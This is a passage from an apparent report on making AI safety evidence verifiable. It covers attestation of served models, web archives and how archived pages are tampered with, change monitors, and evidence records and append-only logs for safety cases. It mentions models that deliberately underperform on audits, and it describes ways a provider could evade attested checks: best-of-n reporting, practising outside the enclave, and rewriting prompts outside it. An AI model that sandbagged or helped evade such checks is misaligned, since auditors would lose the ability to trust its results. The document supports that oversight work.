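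A provider could save money by proving only a random sample of responses. If it proved one response in a thousand, the extra cost would be roughly 7% to 10% of its total cost. That should catch a provider that had replaced the model for everyone, but it would often miss a change that affected only 0.03% of traffic, Anthropic's estimate for the original Fable 5 policy. A million responses would include 300 altered ones, and the chance of sampling any of them is about 26%.

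### What a signature leaves unproved

A valid attestation does not show that the test measures anything useful. An enclave will sign the output of a broken scoring script. It will also sign the score of a model that deliberately underperforms, a possibility that Schnabl and colleagues mention as a problem for audits in general.

A signature also doesn't show that the developer reported every run. Suppose each reply in the ToxicChat test had an independent 2.4% chance of being toxic. One run would produce 12 toxic replies on average, but the best of ten runs would produce about 7. A developer could publish that run with a genuine signature. The enclave publishes an attestation when it starts, so an auditor could look for audits that began but have no reported result. But if the developer has the test questions, it can practise outside the enclave, where nothing is logged. Auditors can reduce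 the problem by keeping the questions secret and agreeing on the number of runs in advance.

The signature also covers only what is inside the enclave. The provider can change filters or routing that run on another computer without affecting the model's hash. Prem, which offers attested models, acknowledges in its documentation that attestation does not prove every detail of scheduling and load balancing. Its gateway chooses where to send each request according to the alias the customer used. Rewriting prompts before they reach the enclave, one of the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5, would also leave the weights unchanged. Customers could detect this if the signed statement included the exact prompt the model received and they compared it with the one they sent.

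Researchers disagree about how far to trust the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop even an attacker with physical access to the machine, though they also cite published attacks on enclaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* is more cautious, stating that these systems are not designed to be secure against physical attackers. Physical security matters most when a developer serves its model from its own data centre, because the audited company then has access to the machines. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's cloud, which separates the developer from the hardware but requires everyone to trust Amazon. They suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. However, a flaw in any one of the systems could then leak the weights or the questions.

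In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reaches a similar judgement about 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial production, but that readiness assumes a cooperative provider. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

### What providers offer now

Abraham and Bucknall collected much of their evidence in May 2026, and several companies have since announced services based on attestation. In September, Cohere launched an encrypted version of Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, customers can confirm before sending any data that the hardware is genuine and is running the exact code they expect. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere also plans to release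 the code for the whole serving system so that independent auditors can examine it. This is progress at one of the nine companies in the scorecard, but a customer would still need a safety evaluation that identifies the same code and weights.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves, says it can prove exactly which model is answering. In June, the company described a service much like the one Schnabl and colleagues had proposed, in which an auditor supplies a test, an AI lab supplies the weights, and the auditor receives only the results. Tinfoil worked on the service with a researcher at Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels.

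The largest developers are at an earlier stage. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI announced in November that it was testing private inference, in which only the attested code can read a customer's prompt. The main purpose of private inference is privacy, which is also the focus of Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*. Miller notes that public logs can preserve the attestations, so an auditor can later check which code was running on a given day. As a reason for caution, he reports that the reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in protected hardware, after a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them.

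The same technology could link a model to its evaluation. A developer would have to publish the hash of the tested weights in its system card and serve customers from an enclave that reports the same hash. No leading developer appears to do both for its main models, and Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that users still cannot check which model has answered them.

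## What web archives and change monitors preserve

An attestation can tie a test result to a model, but a reader still needs the page that explained the test. Some developers keep old versions of their pages online. When they don't, readers depend on web archives, which save copies of pages, and on change monitors, which compare copies from different dates and report the differences. The largest archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. It has saved more than a trillion pages.

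### How an archive captures and replays a page

*Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues) describes how most web archives work. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, takes an address from a queue, downloads what the server sends and stores it in an archive file, usually in WARC format. It then looks for more addresses in the download and adds them to the queue, including those of the images, style sheets and scripts (small programs that run in the visitor's browser) that the page needs. In 2022, a desktop browser made 76 requests to load the median web page.

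When someone opens the capture, replay software rewrites the page's links so that the browser fetches every part from the archive instead of the live web. If the archive has no copy of an image from the same moment, it sends the copy closest in time, which may be years older or newer. This rarely matters for a logo, but if a dashboard keeps its scores in a separate data file, the replay could combine the text from before a correction with the scores from after it. The Wayback Machine's "About this capture" link lists when the crawler saved each part, so readers can check for such mismatches.

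Viewers are harder to capture because they usually load an empty frame, then fetch the data for a neuron or feature only when a visitor requests it. A crawler that doesn't click on anything saves the frame and perhaps one example, so the archive has no data for other features that readers look up later. If each feature takes one request, a crawler making one request per second would need about 18 hours to save the 65,536 features in OpenAI's GPT-4 viewer, and nearly two years for Neuronpedia's 60 million.

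A crawler also receives only the output of the programs and databases on a site's server, not the programs and databases themselves. In a dissertation on rebuilding lost websites, McCown (2007) had to develop a separate technique for recovering these server-side parts, and tested it by restoring an entire digital library.

Some archived pages remain interactive. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis et al., 2025) reports that visitors can still move around the map in the Wayback Machine's copy of OpenStreetMap. The copy on archive.today, another archive, is static because that service removes all scripts and keeps only the page's final appearance.

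An archived page that appears blank on replay may still have its data intact. For more than three years, the Wayback Machine could not fully replay copies of CNN's front page made after 1 November 2016, although its crawler had saved the files correctly. The copies worked once the Internet Archive upgraded its software.

### How many dead pages the Wayback Machine had saved

Pew found that about a quarter of the web pages it sampled were no longer accessible, but an archive may still have copies of them. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up 5.4 million of Pew's addresses in the Wayback Machine, including links from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia.

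| Status of the page | Share of addresses |
|---|---|
| Live, with a copy in the Wayback Machine | 56% |
| Live, without a copy | 18% |
| Dead, with a copy | 16% |
| Dead, without a copy | 10% |

The Wayback Machine had copies of 16 of the 26 dead pages, or about three fifths. *The Missing Link*, an older study by Russell and Kane, found a similar share, with 57% of the missing pages cited in two history journals available in a digital archive.

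The summary at the top of the Internet Archive's post gives a much lower figure, about 15% of the dead pages. But that figure is a share of all the pages from 2013. According to the body of the post, 38% of those pages were dead and the Wayback Machine had 38% of the dead ones, which is roughly 15% of the total. Quoting only the summary makes the archive look much less useful than it is.

But three fifths is probably too high for pages that someone wants to cite. The Wayback Machine seems to have saved nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample only because it had imported recent data from Common Crawl, where Pew also found the pages. The researchers also did not check whether the copies had the right content or dated from the right time. Klein and colleagues found that most web references in research articles have no snapshot from around the publication date. Scores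 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra page changed within three hours, so even a copy from the next day could show the wrong numbers.

The Internet Archive lists several kinds of page that it has trouble saving, including pages that depend heavily on scripts, pages behind logins or paywalls, and sites that block crawlers.

### Sites that block archive crawlers

A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. According to heise's *Fighting AI training*, an analysis by Harvard's Nieman Lab found 382 news sites that restricted the Internet Archive's crawlers in May 2026, over 50% more than in January. Most are local and regional newspapers, but they also include the *New York Times*. Reddit has blocked the archive too. The publishers worry that AI companies will take their articles from the archive to train models. Techdirt quotes the analysis as finding that many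 of the local sites belong to five of the seven largest local newspaper publishers in the United States.

News reports are part of the safety record, even though they are not on AI developers' sites. Much of what is known about the wrong deception figure at the GPT-5 launch comes from reporters who described the chart that day. If a news site blocks web archives and later edits or deletes such a report, readers may have no other copy.

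Robots.txt files are only requests, and in 2017 the Internet Archive announced that it would no longer follow all of them. It seems to be following the recent ones, though, as heise found for *El País* and *Le Monde*.

Blocking can also hide copies that an archive already has. In 2018 the television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had planted offensive posts in her old blog or in the archived copies of it. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering. According to its statement, reproduced under Rosenthal's *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017), a robots.txt request later appeared on the live blog, and the Wayback Machine automatically hid every archived copy without the staff knowing. If the Internet Archive still handles such requests in the same way, a developer could hide the archived copies of all its old system cards by editing one file. Archiveteam's volunteer-maintained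 *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* records sites that are missing for this or other reasons.

### Tampering with archived pages

Other archives helped settle the dispute over Reid's blog. The Library of Congress and archive.today also had the posts, so a forger would have had to break into both of them as well as the Wayback Machine. Agreement between archives is better evidence when they have less in common. Rosenthal, who writes about digital preservation, noted that the Library of Congress used the same capture technology as the Wayback Machine but different storage, while archive.today shared neither.

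Someone can also change how an archived page looks without touching the stored files. Lerner, Kohno and Roesner did this to a 2011 copy of the Reuters home page in *Rewriting History* (2017). The page loaded some content from a domain that nobody owned any longer. The researchers bought the domain and used it to replace a headline and pictures for everyone who opened the copy, then switched the attack off. The Internet Archive has since introduced a defence that blocks many such attacks.

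Kirchner and colleagues studied a threat more relevant to safety evidence: a site owner who wants to change the record of their own pages. Such an owner could make all eight tested archives save something different from what ordinary visitors saw. In seven of them, the owner could also change how a saved page looked long after it was saved. The researchers experimented on their own pages, so their results are not evidence that any AI developer has done this. They reported the problems to the archives in April 2025, and Perma.cc, an archive run by Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, has released fixes.

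The exception among the eight was archive.today, because its static copies contain no scripts that an owner could exploit. But the person who ran the archive could still alter them. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that in January 2026 archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. On 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had altered some archived pages, replacing an alias of their own with the name of the blog's owner. Tom's Hardware also reported the alterations. On 20 February, Wikipedia's editors agreed to remove their links to the archive, which numbered nearly 700,000 on the English edition.

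Some editors objected that many sources survive only on archive.today. That is a real loss, and it shows the risk of relying on one archive. One editor also argued that a single episode did not prove the archive generally unreliable. But if a page exists nowhere else, nobody can tell whether the archive's operator has changed it.

For important uses, such as evidence in court, Rosenthal advises relying on the stored file rather than on how the page looks in a browser. He thinks the Wayback Machine is extremely likely to deliver the same file that its crawler collected. The page's appearance also depends on the browser, scripts and parts of the page that the crawler may have saved at other times.

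### Why hashes of replayed pages rarely match

A reader might try to detect tampering by recording a hash of an archived page and checking it again later. Aturban and colleagues tested this method on 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives. They opened each page 39 times over 14 months, and each time calculated one hash for the page and everything it loaded, excluding banners and other material that archives add.

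Only 12% of the pages produced the same hash in all 39 downloads, as every page would have if nothing had changed. About 40% produced a different hash on the second download, and 16% produced a new hash every time.

Most of the causes they describe were not malicious. One page had a script that picked one of three header images at random. Another lacked an image on 17 November 2017 but had it the next day, because the researchers' visit had prompted the Internet Archive to fetch it. One archive used a security service that disguised email addresses differently on each visit. Archives also upgraded their software, moved to new addresses or failed to respond.

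A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Aturban and colleagues conclude that these ordinary changes can be impossible to tell apart from malicious ones on a large scale. A match, however, is still strong evidence that nothing has changed.

Hashes work on the stored WARC files, because replay software has not altered them. But the Internet Archive does not generally let the public download these files. It publishes hashes for some material, but an archive that changed a file could also change the published hash. This weakness matters more for small private archives. *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) describes a demonstration in which a private archive saved a NASA page on carbon dioxide levels in July and showed altered content at the same address in October.

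*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) proposes publishing the hashes of archived files and saving copies of those hashes in several other archives. Anyone who altered a file would then have to alter the hashes in all those archives too to avoid detection. This protects individual files, but it does not show which files a browser combined into a page on a given day.

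### Repositories and permanent identifiers

Crawlers save pages without the owner's help. Authors can also deposit their own files in a repository that gives each version a permanent identifier.

Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives each version of a deposit its own DOI and gives the whole series another DOI that leads to the newest version. A citation to the series DOI, like a citation to a model alias such as deepseek-chat, may therefore later lead to a different version from the one the writer used. Similarly, an arXiv identifier ending in "v1" always leads to the first version of a paper, while the same identifier without the ending leads to the latest.

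Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, uses identifiers that contain a hash of the code. Anyone with a copy of the code can recalculate the identifier to check the copy, even if Software Heritage no longer exists. A DOI does not allow this check because it is only a label that the repository links to a file.

| Service | What it fixes | Who can remove or hide it | What it cannot hold |
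|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | A public page at a recorded time | The Internet Archive, sometimes at the site owner's request | Pages behind logins, and data that the crawler never requested |
| Perma.cc | One page that a user chose to save | The user for a short time, then Perma.cc | Data that did not load during the capture |
| Zenodo | Deposited files, with a DOI for each version | Zenodo, which normally leaves a notice at the DOI | A working website, or very large datasets |
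| Software Heritage | Source code and its history | Software Heritage, for instance for legal reasons | Most model weights and other large files |
| arXiv | Each version of a paper | arXiv, in rare cases | Web pages and large datasets |

None of the five can guarantee that a copy will last, since each depends on an organisation that could lose its funding or be attacked. In October 2024, attackers took 31 million login records from the Internet Archive and defaced its home page, as Kirchner and colleagues recount.

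### Change monitors and false alarms

An archive may hold hundreds of copies of a page without showing which ones differ. The Internet Archive has 879 copies of a vaccine safety page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A timeline on its Wayback Machine Labs site groups them into four distinct versions.

Change monitors do this kind of comparison as new versions appear. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, runs one called Watchtower for AI companies' policies. Open Terms Archive has followed policies from generative AI services since November 2025, and now checks 56 documents from 11 services twice a day. Its server for this collection is in Germany, so it may receive a different text from the one American customers see. Open Terms Archive also asks volunteers to repair the tracking of documents it can no longer follow.

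A monitor that checks a page every 12 hours can miss a short-lived version. OpenAI's first set of GPT-6 Astra scores was online for less than three hours, so such a monitor would have had less than a one in four chance of capturing it.

Most monitors have the opposite problem of reporting changes that don't matter. ConductAtlas logged three changes to the web pages for OpenAI's system cards in August and September 2026:

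| Page and dates | What differed | How ConductAtlas described it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 20 to 27 August | One new related link | OpenAI added "a reference to a security incident discussion" |
| GPT-5, 5 to 7 September | Related links | OpenAI "removed a reference to a security incident article" |
| GPT-5, 7 to 9 September | Two new related links, and a title missing from the first line | OpenAI replaced three related articles |

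Both alerts came from changes to the "Keep reading" list, but someone who read only the first two descriptions might think that OpenAI had disclosed a security incident in one system card and deleted it from another. ConductAtlas rated the August change low in severity and called it a routine refresh, but only after mentioning the security incident. ConductAtlas (2026) counted three new articles in the September change, but one of them, "An Alien Mind", had been in the list before.

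The GPT-5 page set off two alerts in four days, a rate of about 180 a year. If OpenAI edited the safety text twice in a year, only about one alert in 90 would report a change to that text, and most people would stop reading the alerts long before the year ended.

The same monitor could also miss a serious change. The text that ConductAtlas compared for GPT-5 is only 13 sentences long, because the page just introduces the full system card and links to it. If OpenAI corrected the reversed sycophancy scores in the card, this page would stay the same, so a monitor has to track the linked document as well.

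Monitors can avoid many false alarms by comparing only the main text, but someone has to write a rule for each page to identify that text, and a redesign can break the rule. Comparing pages from the same site would also help. If the same new link appears on dozens of OpenAI's pages on one day, it is almost certainly part of a menu or a list of recent posts.

Datasets need a different kind of comparison because a list of changed lines is hard to interpret when a file has millions of rows. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab is developing Binoc, a tool that compares several snapshots of a dataset and writes a changelog of added or deleted files, changed rows and changes to the structure. It is still in the design phase.

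### Choosing a method for each kind of evidence

A PDF, such as a system card or a safety framework, is the easiest to preserve because it is a single file, which avoids most of the problems that Aturban and colleagues found with replayed pages. A reader can download it, record its hash and ask the Wayback Machine to save the same address. If the archive's copy has the same hash, two parties independently received the same file. If several readers had done this with both of Meta's files labelled "version 1.1", the switch would have been easy to prove. Saving the page that links to the PDF also helps, since it may be the only place that gives the date. A developer can also deposit its own PDFs in a repository, but outsiders may need the copyright holder's permission.

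The best place to preserve a dataset is a repository that assigns a DOI to each version. The deposit needs to contain the data, not just a page of links like the one in Papers with Code's GitHub repository. Neuronpedia's four terabytes would be too much for an ordinary Zenodo deposit, but the data for the few features a paper discusses would fit easily.

Software Heritage suits code because its identifiers can point to one exact revision. With identifiers for the code revisions immediately before and after METR's March 2026 correction, and a fixed copy of the test results, anyone could reproduce both sets of time horizons.

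Preserving an interactive viewer requires a combination of methods. Its owner can deposit the code and data separately, as above. Someone who only wants to cite a few pages can use a recording tool, which saves everything the browser receives as they click through the viewer, including data that an automatic crawler would miss. Aturban and colleagues suggest recording several reloads of a page if it loads different files each time. A screenshot is a useful second copy because it contains no scripts that could change it later, although readers can't explore it.

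A recording preserves only what the person clicked on, and readers cannot use it to try a feature on new text.

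## How a safety case could cite web evidence

A saved copy of a web page helps an auditor only if the auditor knows which claim it supports and whether the publisher has since corrected the page, so whoever writes the safety case has to provide this information. Current guidance for AI has little detail on how to do this, but there is more in older branches of safety engineering.

### Evidence in safety-case guidance

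Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, most of them about AI. Many of these studies present red-teaming results, stress tests or audits as evidence without saying how recent it is, how much it covers or whether anyone could reproduce it. At most a tenth of the studies connect a claim to monitoring after the system's release. Lee and colleagues therefore want every safety case to list its "update triggers", the events after which someone must check a claim again.

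In a "dynamic" safety case, software connects claims to live measurements, so developers would notice changes sooner. But if each new measurement overwrites the last, nobody can later check which measurement supported a claim when a manager approved it. The software would therefore have to save every value it used.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) is stricter. Contractors must draw their evidence from an "information set", the data they produce while designing and analysing the system. They have to:

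- keep enough detail for others to review and repeat the safety work
- control and record its versions, and keep it consistent with the system they deliver
- preserve it for as long as the contract and the law require
- make sure people can still open it as software changes.

A link to a page that the contractor had not saved would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The ministry also disclosed its own changes by offering readers a document that showed every edit since the previous issue. The main edit changed "should" to "shall" throughout the requirements. The ministry acknowledges that machine learning systems will make all this harder because their datasets are large and change quickly.

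Preserving evidence does not guarantee that anyone uses it properly. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review, writes that the aircraft had pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of its fuselage and a history of fuel leaks, and that outsourcing its safety case in 2004 and 2005 produced "a large amount of paper". According to review findings reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems, which prepared much of the case, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". A catastrophic fire hazard involving a hot-air duct had both labels.

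Version control would not have fixed this, because the labels accurately recorded unfinished work. An auditor who traced the case's conclusion back to the list of hazards would have found the gap. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes the same weakness in other military safety cases, which too often store evidence without connecting it to the argument. It quotes Haddon-Cave's phrase for the result, "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper". A company that archived every page it cited, and did nothing else, would have the same problem.

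### A minimal evidence record

A short record for each web source can connect a safety case to the evidence it cites. Suppose a company wants to let Claude Opus 4.6 work on its software overnight without supervision. Its safety case argues that this is acceptable because the model's 50% time horizon is below 13 hours, and cites METR's live time-horizon page. The company's engineers sign the case on 25 February 2026. The table shows what the record for this citation would contain.

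| Field | Entry on 25 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is below 13 hours |
| Figure in the source | About 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours |
| Stored file and hash | Copies of the page and of the data behind its chart, with a hash of each |
| Retrieval date | 25 February 2026, with the time and time zone |
| Author | METR |
| Model snapshot | The exact version METR tested, or "not stated" |
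| Data and code versions | Time Horizon 1.1, and the revision of METR's analysis code |
| Known corrections | None so far |
| When to reopen the argument | If METR changes the figure or its interval, if Anthropic changes the model, or after six months |

The first two rows contradict each other. The engineers might have adapted an older case for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about 5 hours 20 minutes, and changed only the model's name. They could easily miss the contradiction if the case gave only a link, but anyone who has to type the figure directly below the claim will probably notice that 14.5 is more than 13.

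"Not stated" is a useful entry for the model snapshot because it shows the auditor that the engineers looked for the version and could not find it. A blank could mean that they forgot to look.

The reopening rule has to be narrow, or people would soon lose patience with false alarms like those from change monitors. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, suggests a technique that would help. Software computes one hash from a document exactly as it arrived and another from a cleaned copy that contains only the readable text and its structure. For a web page, the first hash identifies the stored file, and the second can trigger the alerts as long as the cleaning also removes menus and lists of related links.

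The record should also include a dated note of who set the limit at 13 hours and why. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, observes that software tools save every version of the code automatically, while teams record changes to their goals haphazardly if at all. Without that note, someone at the company could raise the limit from 13 to 15 hours to get the case through, and even perfect records of METR's page would not show the change.

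The company's approval needs to refer to one exact version of the record. *The Documentation and Traceability Burden of the Indian EV Transition* (2026) recommends the same for electric vehicles, where paperwork for the wrong revision of a part is a leading reason for rejection. If the engineers sign a hash of the record, nobody can change the evidence without invalidating the signature.

### Describing where a figure came from

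The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for provenance called PROV. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on tamper-evident records of AI agents' work, cites its data model, which became an official W3C Recommendation in 2013. PROV has three basic terms:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed characteristics, such as a results file or a web page as it stood on one day.
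- An **activity** is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as running a script.
- An **agent** is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

Named relations connect them. The table shows some of these relations for METR's figures for Opus 4.6, including the corrected 12-hour estimate that METR published on 3 March.

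| Relation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| used | February calculation | METR's test results |
| wasGeneratedBy | 14.5-hour estimate | February calculation |
| wasAssociatedWith | February calculation | METR |
| used | March calculation | The same test results |
| wasGeneratedBy | 12-hour estimate | March calculation |
| wasRevisionOf | 12-hour estimate | 14.5-hour estimate |
| specializationOf | Time-horizon page on 25 February | Time-horizon page in general |

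Both calculations used the same test results, so METR must have changed the method without testing the model again. If it had rerun the test, the March calculation would point to a different results file. OpenAI did not give readers this information when it changed the scores on its GPT-6 Astra page.

The last row describes the basic problem with a bare link. The link identifies only the page in general, but the claim depends on the page as it stood on one day. PROV treats that day's version as a separate entity with its own hash.

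If METR finds a fault in the February calculation, software can follow these relations to list every estimate that came from it and every claim that depends on those estimates. But PROV is only a format for recording relations, and it doesn't prevent anyone from entering a false one or editing a true one later.

### An append-only log

The company keeps its own records, so after METR's correction someone could change 14.5 to 12 in the February entry. An append-only log would expose that edit, because people can add entries at the end but cannot alter or delete earlier ones without leaving a trace. To correct a mistake, the company adds a new entry that refers to the old one.

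Such logs usually arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree. Suppose a log has eight entries. The software hashes each entry, joins the eight hashes into four pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs and hashes the four results to get two, and hashes those two together to get a single hash, called the root. The operator publishes the root.

An auditor who wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log starts by hashing that entry. The operator then supplies three more hashes:

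1. The hash of entry 4. Combining it with the hash of entry 3 gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. The hash for entries 1 and 2. Combining it with the previous result gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. The hash for entries 5 to 8. Combining it with the previous result gives the root.

If the result matches the published root, the log contains entry 3 exactly as the auditor has it, because with a sound hash function it is practically impossible to find a different entry that leads to the same root.

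Each step doubles the number of entries covered, so three steps cover 2³ = 8 entries and 20 steps cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The auditor needs one hash from the operator at each step. With 32-byte hashes, a 20-step proof takes 640 bytes, while downloading the hashes of all the entries would take about 34 megabytes. If the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash.

A single safety case might have only a few hundred records, so an auditor could download them all. The tree is worth using when many developers share one public log, or when most entries are confidential and the auditor is allowed to see only a few.

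The root has to be stored somewhere the company cannot change it. If only the company has a copy, it can edit an entry, rebuild the tree and publish the new root undetected. The company could send each new root to a regulator and a web archive. An auditor with an old root can ask for a proof that the current log begins with the entries the old root covered, in the same order. A dishonest company might still show different roots to different people, so the recipients need to compare them from time to time.

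Readers cannot use a log to discover evidence that nobody entered in it. If the engineers saved three pages about the model's abilities but logged only the most reassuring one, every proof would still succeed.

### The 13-hour claim after the correction

Suppose an auditor reviews the company's safety case a week after METR's correction.

| The auditor's question | With only a link | With the record |
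|---|---|---|
| Does the page support the claim? | Yes, it gives about 12 hours | It does now, but it gave 14.5 hours when the company signed |
| Did METR test the model again? | The page mentions a correction but not which models it affected | No, METR recalculated from the same results |
| What did the engineers see? | There is no way to tell | The stored copy, with its hash and date |
| What else needs checking? | Possibly everything that cites the page | The claims that depend on the February calculation |

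With only the link, the auditor would approve the claim even though the cited evidence contradicted it on the day the engineers signed it. An auditor could also wrongly suspect a correct claim. If the company had signed on 10 March, when the page gave 12 hours, an auditor who had read 14.5 hours in an old newsletter might think the company had misquoted METR. A record of the page from 10 March would show that the company had quoted it correctly.

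The Military Aviation Authority distinguishes a safety case, which people keep updating, from a safety case report, which captures the case at one point in time. The engineers should therefore leave the 25 February report unchanged, including its mistake. They should add a new evidence record to the safety case with the corrected figure and a note explaining why it changed, and keep the old record.

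The correction does not affect every claim in the same way. Suppose the case makes five claims about the model:

| Claim | What to do after the correction |
|---|---|
| Its 50% horizon is below 13 hours | Recheck, because the estimate has crossed the limit |
| Its 80% horizon is below 65 minutes | Recheck, because the correction generally raised 80% horizons |
| Its 50% horizon is less than three times that of Opus 4.5 | Recalculate with corrected figures for both models |
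| It has solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once | Leave, because the count does not depend on the fitted curve |
| It cannot reach the company's payment system | Leave, because the evidence is the company's own access test |

If the 80% horizon rose from 63 to 71 minutes, the second claim, which was true in February, would be false in March. This is easy to overlook because the correction lowered the headline figure, which looks like good news for the company. The overall conclusion that unsupervised work is acceptable also needs another look, because it depends on the first two claims.

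Even the corrected figure supports the first claim only weakly. METR's 95% interval was 6 to 98 hours before the correction and 5.3 to 66 hours after it, so 13 hours is well inside both.

The correction moved METR's estimate below the 13-hour limit, but the evidence for the claim changed little. By a rough calculation, the chance that the true horizon is below 13 hours rose only from about 40% in February to about 54% in March. This calculation treats the true horizon as equally likely to be above or below METR's estimate, with uncertainty on each side following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

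For strong evidence, the company would need the upper end of the interval to be below 13 hours, but both 98 and 66 hours are far above that.

The same problem can arise in any argument that compares a measurement with a limit. Lee and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for such arguments, but their example leaves them out. In it, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. If the interval around 0.18 reached 0.40, the conclusion would not follow.

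The company would do better with an argument that needs less precision. For instance, it could try to show that its monitoring would catch a harmful change to the software even if the model could complete tasks that take people several days. METR's revision would then have little effect on the argument.

### Versioned system cards and experiment logs

Outsiders could fill in these records more easily if developers published the information in a standard form. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes system cards that a program generates whenever a developer builds a new version of a system. The program collects the model version, test results, safeguards and known hazards from the developer's own databases. It checks that the required fields are there, signs the card and gives it a version number. Customers get one copy to read and another that their software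 can process. A customer could, for example, block the installation of any system whose card lists a hazard without a safeguard.

In their worked example, users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the hazard an identifier, ASH-2025-0142, adjusts a filter and the chatbot's standing instructions, and publishes version 1.3 of the card. The changelog lists the hazard and the three parts of the card that changed, which makes it more specific than most of the safety framework changelogs that Zhu examined.

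The example has its own gaps, though. The changelog skips from version 1.0 to 1.2. In the entry for 1.2, the developer states that it adjusted "model parameters" to make the chatbot faster and that this affected no safety components, but cites no test. The entry for 1.3 links to an incident report that only the developer's staff can open. A signature would prove that the developer wrote these entries, but it would not prove that the faster chatbot was as safe as the slower one.

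Hicsonmez and colleagues instead propose two checks that reviewers would carry out on the results of machine learning papers before publication. In the first, the authors submit the logs that their software saved during training and testing, and reviewers compare them with the numbers in the paper. In the second, the authors submit the model's outputs and the scoring code, and a reviewer runs the code to see whether it produces the published score. Reviewers would then mark the results as consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable.

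Five experienced reviewers tried the second check. A short script took them about 5 minutes on average, and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. The check is much less work than repeating an experiment and does not require access to the model.

| | Versioned system card | Experiment-log check |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The developer's software | The researchers and their reviewers |
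| What it catches | Missing information and unannounced changes | Copying errors and scoring mistakes |
| What it can miss | A wrong result that the program copies faithfully | Forged outputs, or test questions in the training data |
| When it happens | With every new version | Once, before publication |

The mistakes in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch show why automated copying and review are both useful. A program that copied scores straight from the results would not have swapped the two sycophancy scores in the system card. A reviewer who compared the launch slides with the test logs would have caught the wrong deception rate. Neither method would have shown whether the deception test was a good one.

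The two proposals could also work together. If a system card included the hash of each results file, a reviewer could rerun the scoring code on exactly that file. Anyone citing the card could copy the hash into an evidence record.

For safety evaluations, the second proposal would need to restrict access to some experiment logs. The log of a biological weapons test may contain the model's most dangerous answers, so only reviewers with permission to see them could check it. Hicsonmez and colleagues expect few objections to sharing logs because logs "hardly raise any issues regarding privacy, licensing or security", which is reasonable for most machine learning papers.

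### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

Records take time to make and more time to maintain. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect developers to see their cards as slowing innovation, so they propose automating the work. Automation helps a developer whose information is already in its own databases, but it helps less when a company cites other people's web pages, because somebody has to decide which passage matters and find out which model the publisher tested. At 15 minutes each, records for 20 sources would take about five hours, and reopening an argument could easily take longer.

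The Ministry of Defence accepts that updating a safety case costs money, but warns that an outdated one can lead people to misjudge a risk. It leaves contractors to judge whether a change is worth an update. A company can use the same judgement to decide which sources need a full record. METR's figure needs one because the 13-hour claim would be unsupported without it. A news article that only provides background needs just a saved copy and a date. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* includes, among the review's general criticisms of safety cases, that they can cost far more than the risk justifies. The same criticism would apply to a company that made a full record of every source.

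Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, such as a customer's data, unreleased test questions or instructions for bypassing a safeguard. The developer can instead create a sealed record by publishing the file's hash in the log and keeping the file private. An auditor who later receives the file can compare hashes to confirm that it is the one the developer recorded on the date in the log.

The developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and give the auditor that number too. Otherwise, if the file is short, an outsider may be able to guess its contents, for instance by hashing every plausible test score until one matches. An independent body should also hold an encrypted copy, because the developer might lose or destroy the file, leaving the auditor with a hash and nothing to compare it with. Lee and colleagues propose a registry where oversight organisations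 could store and compare safety cases, and sealed files could be stored there as well.

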